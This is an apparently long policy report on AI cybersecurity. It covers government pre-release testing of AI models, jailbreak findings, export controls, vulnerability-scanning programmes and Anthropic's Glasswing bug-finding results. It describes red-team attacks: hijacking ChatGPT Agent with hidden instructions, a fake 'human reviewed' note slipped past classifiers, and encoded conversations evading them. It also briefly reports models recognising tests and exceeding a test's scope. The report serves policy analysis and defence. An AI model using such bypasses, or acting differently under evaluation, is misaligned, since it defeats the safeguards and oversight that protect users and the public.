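Planting flaws lets organisers calculate the share that a system finds, which is impossible for real software because nobody knows how many flaws it has. But the organisers choose how hard the flaws are. In the AI Cyber Challenge, they made many of the flaws in Wireshark and two other programs easy to find because those tasks were meant to test repair. The 86% therefore depends on their choices and may not hold for, say, a hospital's software, where flaws that have survived years of use and testing are likely to be harder to find. The contest systems also needed software that someone had already prepared for fuzzing, and much of the software in old power station and hospital equipment hasn't been.

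The value for money is just as uncertain. The prizes and the bonus came to about $30 million, and the final and the bonus period produced roughly 110 real flaws, or about $280,000 per flaw. That would be a very poor return on a bug bounty, but DARPA was mainly paying for research and for tools that people could keep using. The value therefore depends more on whether those tools would exist anyway. General coding agents could already repair half of the planted flaws when given a proof, and by the following spring AI companies had models that found flaws on a far larger scale. The contest may have sped up this work, or it may have paid for something that was about to happen.

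A fairer test would randomly assign a few hundred open-source projects to three groups. One would get a contest system, another human auditors or paid maintainer time at the same cost, and the third nothing extra. After a year, researchers would count the serious flaws outsiders had reported in each group and the attacks that had exploited them. The test would cost much less than the original prizes, but nobody involved in the challenge has announced one.

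## Government testing of AI models before release

A government testing body can examine a developer's models before release and work on them for months, whereas contests bring in outsiders for a few days. This gives the body a chance to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. It looks for weaknesses in a model's defences and measures how much the model would help an attacker.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have done most of the publicly known testing. CAISI is now called CAISSI, but nearly every account of its tests uses the older name.

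### How a test works

The developer and the government first sign an agreement on access and confidentiality, though neither British nor American law requires developers to do so. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so every major American developer was taking part.

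The developer then gives the testers much more access than a customer gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received: models with all, some or none of their safeguards, documents on how the safeguards work, and live scores from the classifiers, separate AI programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Testers can build an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer of safeguards. OpenAI also switched off its account bans for the British testers, so they could continue after triggering alarms that would have shut out an ordinary user.

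Testers also need models without safeguards to measure capability, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and anyone who stole its weights or bypassed its safeguards could use that ability. The British institute measures hacking skill in simulated networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps, and testers count how many the model completes within a limit on the amount of text it can process. Another simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos in the institute's tests, but no model had completed the industrial attack.

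The institute tests the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. The most serious is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests.

The testers privately report the attacks they find to the developer. The developer reproduces each attack and chooses a fix, which might be an ordinary software patch, a better filter, more training for the model or stricter enforcement against abusive accounts. The testers then attack the new version, and the cycle continues until the developer decides to release the model, a decision neither institute can block.

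### Two testers of very different sizes

CAISI has about $15m to spend in 2026, with $10m from Congress and $5m from a two-year, $10m government loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that, which would be a little under $90m, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The £120m over four years in Britain's October budget is presumably on top of the institute's existing funding, since it comes to only £30m a year.

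The British institute also has better connections within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). But no statute defines its job, so the White House can easily change its leadership or work. In April 2026 officials removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's new order on AI security.

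A bill in the House of Representatives would give CAISI a legal basis and raise its funding to $20m, the most that House spending rules allow. A separate draft bill would authorise $100m, but its sponsors had not introduced it by the summer.

Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute may be better at finding them, which would not be surprising given its budget. But the developers choose what goes into those documents, and some of CAISI's work is classified.

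### Flaws that testing got fixed

The best-documented American case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two ordinary software flaws in it and at first thought attackers could not use them. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

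OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but it did not report that CAISI repeated the attack afterward. CAISI had used early access to learn how the system was built, but it red-teamed the released product, so customers were exposed until the fix.

In May 2025, staff at the British institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. From the start, they attacked each prototype again after OpenAI strengthened it, and the two sides met roughly every week. The staff filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these led to changes in the product's software, stricter enforcement or more training for the classifiers. OpenAI also repaired settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering its moderation system.

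OpenAI says that by the end of testing, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still get past them, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. An ordinary user who tried the same thing would probably have been banned before succeeding.

Anthropic had both institutes attack its classifiers. The testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. They also found a universal jailbreak that encoded the whole harmful conversation so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic redesigned the system because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack. Both institutes tested later versions, but Anthropic gives no success rates from before and after the changes. When it published its account, Anthropic was still addressing an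 automated system, built by the testers, that could turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day in September 2025, and both had an interest in choosing cases that ended well. The AI Security Institute linked to the posts approvingly, so it presumably had no major objection to the facts. The accounts are good evidence that outside testers find flaws the companies have missed and that companies fix some of them quickly, but they don't give the share of reported flaws that companies fix.

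More recent cases are less reassuring. When testing GPT-5.5, the British institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

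OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it reproduces, mitigates and retests each reported jailbreak. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on powerful chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

### Whether safeguards are getting stronger

The British institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* gives the main figure on safeguards, which is how long the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI publishes some of its own measurements.

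| Measure | Earlier | Later | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find a universal jailbreak | Minutes | Several hours, some model generations later | AI Security Institute |
| Score for resisting known prompt injections when using search and other tools (maximum 1) | 0.42 (GPT-5.1) | 0.91 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |
| Refusals in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI |
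| Resistance to long, adaptive jailbreak attempts, without outer safeguards | GPT-5.5 | About the same (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |

Most of these figures show a large improvement. In the cyber tests, for example, the share of requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, but OpenAI chose the requests. The institute's figure comes from outside the companies, but it depends partly on the skill of the testers, who improve with practice. The UK government acknowledged that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

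Jailbroken models have also become more dangerous. The institute found that models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 10% two years earlier. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete without help was doubling about every eight months, which would be an eightfold increase in two years. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to find a jailbreak, but a successful one gives the attacker a much more capable assistant.

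### The voluntary framework and the export controls

Under the June 2026 order, as printed in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day period.

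The order ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

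The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's description, in which the order concerned reported ways to get around the models' safeguards. Assessing how serious such a problem is would be an obvious job for CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its findings had little influence on the decision, which officials and business leaders close to the president were fighting over. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the move and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reports.

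Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable returned the next day. It had been unavailable for almost three weeks. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the models had become safer or the two sides had merely settled their dispute.

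While the controls were in force, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, and released the model widely on 9 July after officials approved it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that complying with such a request is hardly voluntary when the company has just seen a competitor lose its main product. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

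The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified but objects to the lack of published rules. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. This seems reasonable because a government that can test a model but never stop its release would have to ignore the worst test results.

Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework and that the campaign group Protect Democracy had criticized the secrecy.

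Governments have good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the government would want to hide what it learns about a model's usefulness for attack. Neither reason applies to the testing procedure, so officials could publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can appeal.

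### Britain loses access and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before, and that American testers did get access. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. The White House had reportedly asked them to keep the models from foreign governments until American officials had finished their tests.

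A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that his staff had tested another model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. The policy must have been either newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

The institute could still test the models after launch, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that it would miss the period when the developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the models. This would be a serious loss if GPT-5.6 is typical, because each round of testing before its launch found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI to block.

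*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that in October American developers could again share models early with Britain without upsetting the US administration. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan had lobbied for the change and also credited a summit with King Charles III. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

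The interruption lasted about six weeks. Britain had the larger and better-funded institute, long-standing agreements with both companies and a good record of finding flaws, but it still lost access once the US government objected. South Korea had lost access to Mythos in the same way in June.

### What the tests can't show

Most results never become public. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the most commonly mentioned examples of its published work are about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Outsiders have no full list of the flaws that testers have reported and developers have fixed, so they cannot calculate a fix rate like the one for FuzzingBrain's reports to open-source projects.

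The developer decides which version the testers see and for how long. If it changes the model or its filters afterwards, the results may not apply to the released product. The tests can also be unrealistic. The British institute says its simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. Models can also go beyond the scope of a test, as they did in one of the institute's cyber tests in July 2026, which OpenAI has described.

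Government testers also face the problem that capable models can recognise a test, which DARPA wants university teams to study. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, found signs in 41.1% of samples that GPT-6 Astra knew it was being tested when it was reasoning at length. This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour as a result. The problem matters most for tests of whether an agent follows its operator's rules, and less for jailbreak tests, where a successful attack is a failure of the safeguards whatever the model suspected.

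Even a much safer model might not make a country safer, because attackers can use a different one. The White House told developers in August that the framework would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Users can remove the safeguards from such a model and run it where no company can monitor them. Better safeguards on the leading American models would then mainly deny attackers the abilities that the best open models lack.

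Safeguards also get in the way of defenders. OpenAI says its safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier ones, and acknowledges that they cause friction for legitimate users. A security team may take longer to find a flaw if the model refuses its request.

Developers could use their own logs to produce better evidence of outcomes. For each jailbreak that testers reported, developers could publish how many real users had tried something similar and how many had succeeded, before and after the fix. These figures would miss attackers who had moved to other models, but they would show whether the testers were finding the weaknesses that criminals use.

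### Civilian or intelligence testers

By May 2026, American spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should do the testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June order gave the NSA a central role. In August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not say which companies had agreed.

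The NSA knows how hostile states attack and can test a model against classified networks, which a civilian body usually can't do. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to get early access to models that are useful for hacking. He also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

The main objection to having the NSA test models is that it attacks networks as well as defending them. Defense One cites a *New York Times* report that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This dual role gives the agency a reason to want models that are good at hacking and to keep quiet about flaws it might use. As a result, developers may be less open with it, and foreign customers may trust its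 findings less.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, while agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time, a drawback when the whole window is 30 days.

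Civilian testers can also tell more people what they find. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed to its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses decide whether to use the models in a way that classified reports could not have.

But housing CAISI in the civilian Commerce Department creates its own conflict of interest, because the department exists to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments for that reason. CAISI is also very small for the job, and developers could wait a long time for results if they all submitted models at once.

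Governments can use both civilian institutes and intelligence agencies to test AI models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce, run by the institute now called CAISI, that brought the NSA and other agencies into its tests. Britain's institute is civilian but works with the cyber agency inside GCHQ, and in 2025 it appointed a former GCHQ chief AI officer as interim director. The NSA is better placed to measure what a model could do to a classified network. Searching for jailbreaks needs much less secret knowledge, and the British institute already does it well and publishes some of the results. If the US made CAISI responsible for finding jailbreaks, it would also have to fund a team closer in size to the British one.

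## Programme records: how fast flaws are found and fixed

When government testers report a flaw in an AI model, the developer rarely publishes how long the repair took. Programmes that search ordinary software for flaws publish more, including how fast organisations fix the flaws they find. But these records cover cyber security in general, and AI appears in them mostly as a tool for finding flaws, so they show little about how quickly anyone repairs an AI model.

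### Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service

The Vulnerability Monitoring Service continuously scans the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 British public bodies, including departments, hospitals and councils. It looks for around 1,000 types of weakness, tells the organisation how to fix what it finds, and tracks each problem until it is resolved. The UK government published the results in a press release of 26 February 2026, *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*.

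| Measure | Before the service | With the service |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix domain-name flaws | 50 days | 8 days |
| Median time to fix other flaws | 53 days | 32 days |
| Backlog of critical domain-name flaws | No figure | Down 75% |
| Confirmed flaws resolved | No figure | About 400 a month |

Domain-name flaws are errors in the records that connect a web address to the right computer. An attacker who exploits one can send visitors from a genuine government address to a fake site. Fixing one often means correcting a record, while other flaws may need a new version of a program that staff must test first. That probably explains why the time to fix domain-name flaws fell so much further. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the service had cut the time to fix "identified weaknesses" from 50 days to eight, but those figures apply only to domain-name flaws (Muncaster,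 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

The press release also confuses the time a flaw goes unnoticed with the time it takes to fix. Its main text says that a domain-name flaw could once "go unnoticed for nearly 2 months" and that the service has cut this to eight days, but the notes at the end say the times run from the alert to the fix. If an error appeared on 1 March, the scanner detected it on 11 March and a council corrected it on 19 March, the time to fix would be eight days, but attackers would have had 18 days to use the flaw. Regular scanning should also speed up detection, so the service may have done more good than its figures show. The baseline is harder to interpret, because the release doesn't explain how officials timed repairs from an alert before the service was sending alerts.

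Faster repairs leave fewer flaws open on any given day. If flaws appear and are fixed at the same steady rate, the number open equals the number appearing each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. With 400 new flaws a month and an average of 53 days (1.74 months) to fix each one, about 700 are open at any time. If the average falls to 32 days (1.05 months), about 420 are open. An attacker would then find 40% fewer open flaws, although just as many new ones appear.

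The same formula gives a rough check on the domain-name figures. If new flaws appear at a steady rate, cutting the time to fix them from 50 days to eight would reduce the number of open flaws by 84%. The government reports a 75% fall in critical open flaws, which is close enough to suggest that the improvement is real.

The formula needs averages, but the government published medians, which hide the slowest cases. If a hospital fixes nine flaws in eight days each and the tenth takes 500 days, the median is eight days and the mean is 57. The slowest repairs are probably on old systems that are hard to update, and some of those run important services. The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning* notes that the government blames its reliance on legacy technology for much of its trouble with cyber defence.

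The figures also have no comparison group, and departments had other reasons to speed up. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, warned that the cyber threat was severe and advancing quickly. That warning might have led departments to repair their systems faster even without the new service. Future results will be even harder to attribute to the service, because on the day it published the figures the government also announced a new profession to recruit and train cyber staff.

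Selection effects are a smaller problem for the UK government's Vulnerability Monitoring Service than for most programmes, at least in central government, because its results don't come only from keen volunteers. The *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires all central departments, and the public bodies attached to them, to let the service scan their systems. Any that opt out have to tell the Government Digital Service, which runs it. But a compulsory programme leaves few similar organisations outside it to compare with. If organisations joined at different times, officials could still compare those already receiving alerts with those waiting to join.

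Experiments suggest that alerts can speed up fixes. After the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on about 150,000 vulnerable computers (*The Matter of Heartbleed*). They randomly divided the operators into two groups and alerted one group first. Eight days later, the alerted group had patched 39.5% of its computers and the other group 26.8%. *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), by Li and colleagues, compared different kinds of message. A detailed message sent directly to the system's owner worked best, leading an extra 11% of contacts to fix the problem, but most contacts still did nothing.

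A government service has advantages over a stranger's email because the recipient knows the sender and the sender follows up. The two experiments make it likely that the British service caused at least some of the improvement, but neither they nor the British figures measured breaches. The Record reported that officials did not disclose how often attackers had exploited the flaws, or whether the total number of flaws or compromises had changed.

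The service can also prevent only certain kinds of attack, because its scanner checks from the outside for known weaknesses. It can't detect a stolen password, an employee opening a malicious attachment, or a flaw nobody has recorded yet. About 400 flaws a month across 6,000 organisations is an average of one per organisation every 15 months, which seems low for a large hospital trust.

### Frontier AI on government code

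Britain has tried using frontier models to look for less familiar flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, ran weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to examine the government's public code, which attackers can also read. Public code was a convenient place to start because it had already been checked before publication, so teams could give it to an AI company with little extra review.

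In a month, the teams produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on AI models, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. That is about £32 per finding, but, like DARPA's $152 per task, it excludes salaries. Staff already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections in place. The government says its teams have fixed all the critical flaws and that it found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Muncaster's article, however, describes all 407 as patched.

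The best example is a flaw in the automated jobs attached to the code of an important digital service. These jobs run when somebody proposes a change to the code, and safeguards apply to proposals from strangers. But one job started when somebody posted a comment, and the safeguards did not cover comments. An outsider could have posted a comment containing commands, and the government's automation would have run them. The attacker could then have stolen access keys and perhaps altered the code.

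Each team built its own system. One passed every project through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous one's work. Another ran ordinary scanners first and had a model investigate what they found. A third turned the lessons from an audit of several hundred services into reusable instructions for a model. In all three, people checked the important results. The government concluded that system design mattered more than model choice, and that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well. If so, losing access to the newest American models would harm this work less than it harms pre-release testing, and attackers wouldn't need the newest models to find the same flaws.

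The case study claims that AI models traced flaws across several services, which traditional scanners can't do. That is plausible, but the study doesn't report how many flaws the scanners alone found in the same code, so it is unclear how much the AI added.

By October, according to ITPro, the government was reporting that officials in two pilots had found and fixed over 1,000 flaws in government software with help from frontier models. The hackathons were probably one of the pilots, so adding their 407 findings to the 1,000 would probably count them twice. The other pilot would then account for roughly 600 flaws. That figure is approximate because some of the hackathon findings needed no repair, while the government describes the 1,000 as flaws it has fixed. The monitoring service's 400 flaws a month are separate, since they come from scanning live systems.

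The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a smaller exercise on a test copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used frontier models to look for badly configured settings, and they found and fixed several real problems. The coordination centre's next phase will add more departments and extend the search to code that is not public. That code may contain more flaws because outsiders have never been able to inspect it, but sending it to an AI company is also riskier.

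### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose members search their software with Mythos, is a much larger test of the same idea. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. Only Anthropic's own search has a detailed public record, so the record leaves out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs in its own products.

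The partners' public results are good. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. But these figures come from the companies and Anthropic, and firms with disappointing results have less reason to publish theirs.

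For open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) gives the following figures as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

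Some flaws skip a stage. Outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of the reported flaws, while Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that review. Many confirmed flaws are still unreported because neither Anthropic nor the firms have had time to write to the maintainers.

The press mostly reported fewer fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that only 217 flaws had been fixed after seven months. It summarises *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. The 217 come from Anthropic's ledger, a public register that hides the details of each flaw until it is safe to publish them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 include these 217. The other 412 apparently have a patch, but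 their ledger entries don't yet show it.

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, or 4% if only the ledger's fixes count. Even 12% is low. Both percentages would be much lower as a share of all 37,966 candidates, but that total includes candidates that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix.

Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms rest on misreadings. It describes 7,349 findings as public, but that is the number of ledger entries, most of which reveal nothing about the flaw. VulnCheck also takes the sudden rise in duplicates, to more than 1,650, as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic waited. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates still count against the programme, because many had already gone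 to maintainers as separate reports, and Anthropic had to lower its total of reported flaws in November as a result.

It is also too early to calculate a final fix rate, because maintainers normally get 90 days and many of the flaws were listed too recently. The ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported and awaiting a fix in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) and 4,866 in November, so more than half had been added in about two months. VulnCheck's finding that the ledger gained only 15 fixes over the same period is more worrying, though the ledger is slow to record fixes.

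A longer comparison is less dramatic. In May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. By November the share was 12%, while the number of reports had grown almost tenfold. The May figures cover only serious flaws, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that maintainers fixed many more flaws than before and still fell further behind. Anthropic has the dates to show this properly, and could publish the share of flaws reported in, say, June that maintainers had fixed after three months and after six.

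**How many of the flaws are real.** Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. The firms review the most serious-looking flaws first, so the rest may be less reliable. The rate also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

Results were much worse for curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of devices. Anthropic sent its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl has published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. About three-quarters of the assessed reports were wrong. curl is only one project, and it is well tested, so most of its easy flaws were fixed long ago. But these reports came through a service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so they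 may be a fair guide to the quality of unchecked AI findings.

**Whether attackers would have used the flaws.** VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two, or 0.45%. It sees this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about the danger. The figure is hard to interpret because the project aims to have maintainers fix flaws before attackers hear of them, and flaws fixed that early will not be exploited. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, according to a November report in the French outlet Clubic that also relies on VulnCheck's data. At that rate, six of the 442 would have been exploited, and the difference between six and two could be chance.

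### Why maintainers are the bottleneck

A model can examine a thousand projects at once, but a maintainer, often a volunteer working in the evenings, has to handle each report. They must reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a security flaw, fix it without breaking anything else, test the fix and publish a new release. The Indian Express reports that serious bugs found by Mythos took about two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

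The rate at which reports arrive matters more than the time each one takes. A project that can handle ten reports a month keeps up if it receives nine. If it receives 15, its backlog grows by five every month, and a tool that finds more flaws makes it grow faster. The average time to fix is then misleading too, because maintainers quickly fix the reports they choose to handle and never fix the others.

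Anthropic has run into the same limit, since its outside firms can't check candidates as fast as the models produce them. In October it launched an opt-in scanner for open-source projects and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, though removing duplicates later lowered that figure. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but they have to check it themselves. Since 26 October, Stenberg's project, curl, has responded to the general flood of reports by accepting those of low and medium severity only as public issues, so it no longer has to handle them in confidence.

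Exaggerated severity ratings add to maintainers' work because they give little help in deciding which flaws to fix first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Checking before reporting seems to help a lot. Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, also uses AI to search open-source software. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with a check and a reproducible demonstration, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. FuzzingBrain, the contest team that went on to search real software, got 58% of its reported flaws fixed. Neither rate is directly comparable with Glasswing's, since the smaller projects could choose maintainers likely to respond and did not overwhelm them with reports. But sending fewer and better reports is partly why checking helps, because it leaves maintainers more time for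 repairs.

Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a further $35 million in credits for using its models. The credits will help if the models write good patches, but volunteers who are short of time would probably prefer a salary.

A patch protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic's count of patched flaws includes those whose fixes few users have installed. Attackers can also use a fix to locate the flaw. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to build an attack on a newly published flaw within minutes. In March, the security firm Mandiant found that attacks came an average of seven days before the patch.

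VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries between January and 9 November 2026 in the CVE list, the international register that gives each publicly known flaw a number. Only 442 of them, about 0.5%, were Anthropic's. The total is nearly twice that for the whole of 2025. Most of the flaws had probably existed for years, and people and AI tools are now finding them faster, so the rise does not mean that software suddenly became less secure. A country's count of recorded flaws therefore mainly measures how hard people are looking. The quality of the records may be falling too. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI tools are overwhelming the register, which banks rely on to know what to patch.

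### The US Treasury's clearinghouse

A clearinghouse could reduce maintainers' work by checking reports and removing duplicates before passing them on. The June executive order required the US Treasury to set one up within 30 days, and the White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. South Korea's vulnerability centre does a similar job, but Gold Eagle has a broader role. It is supposed to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm which flaws are real, rank them and help distribute the patches.

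Most of Gold Eagle's reporting goes through an existing system. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes software that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, a coordinated disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute's analysts then contact whoever can fix the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the institute cannot afford enough analysts. Reports could then wait weeks or months, and the bottleneck would have moved from maintainers to the government's contractor.

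Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the initiative coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them. Its success therefore depends on who contributes. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*) that getting industry to take part could be one of its biggest challenges. Anthropic has said it will participate, but the administration has not named the companies involved, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

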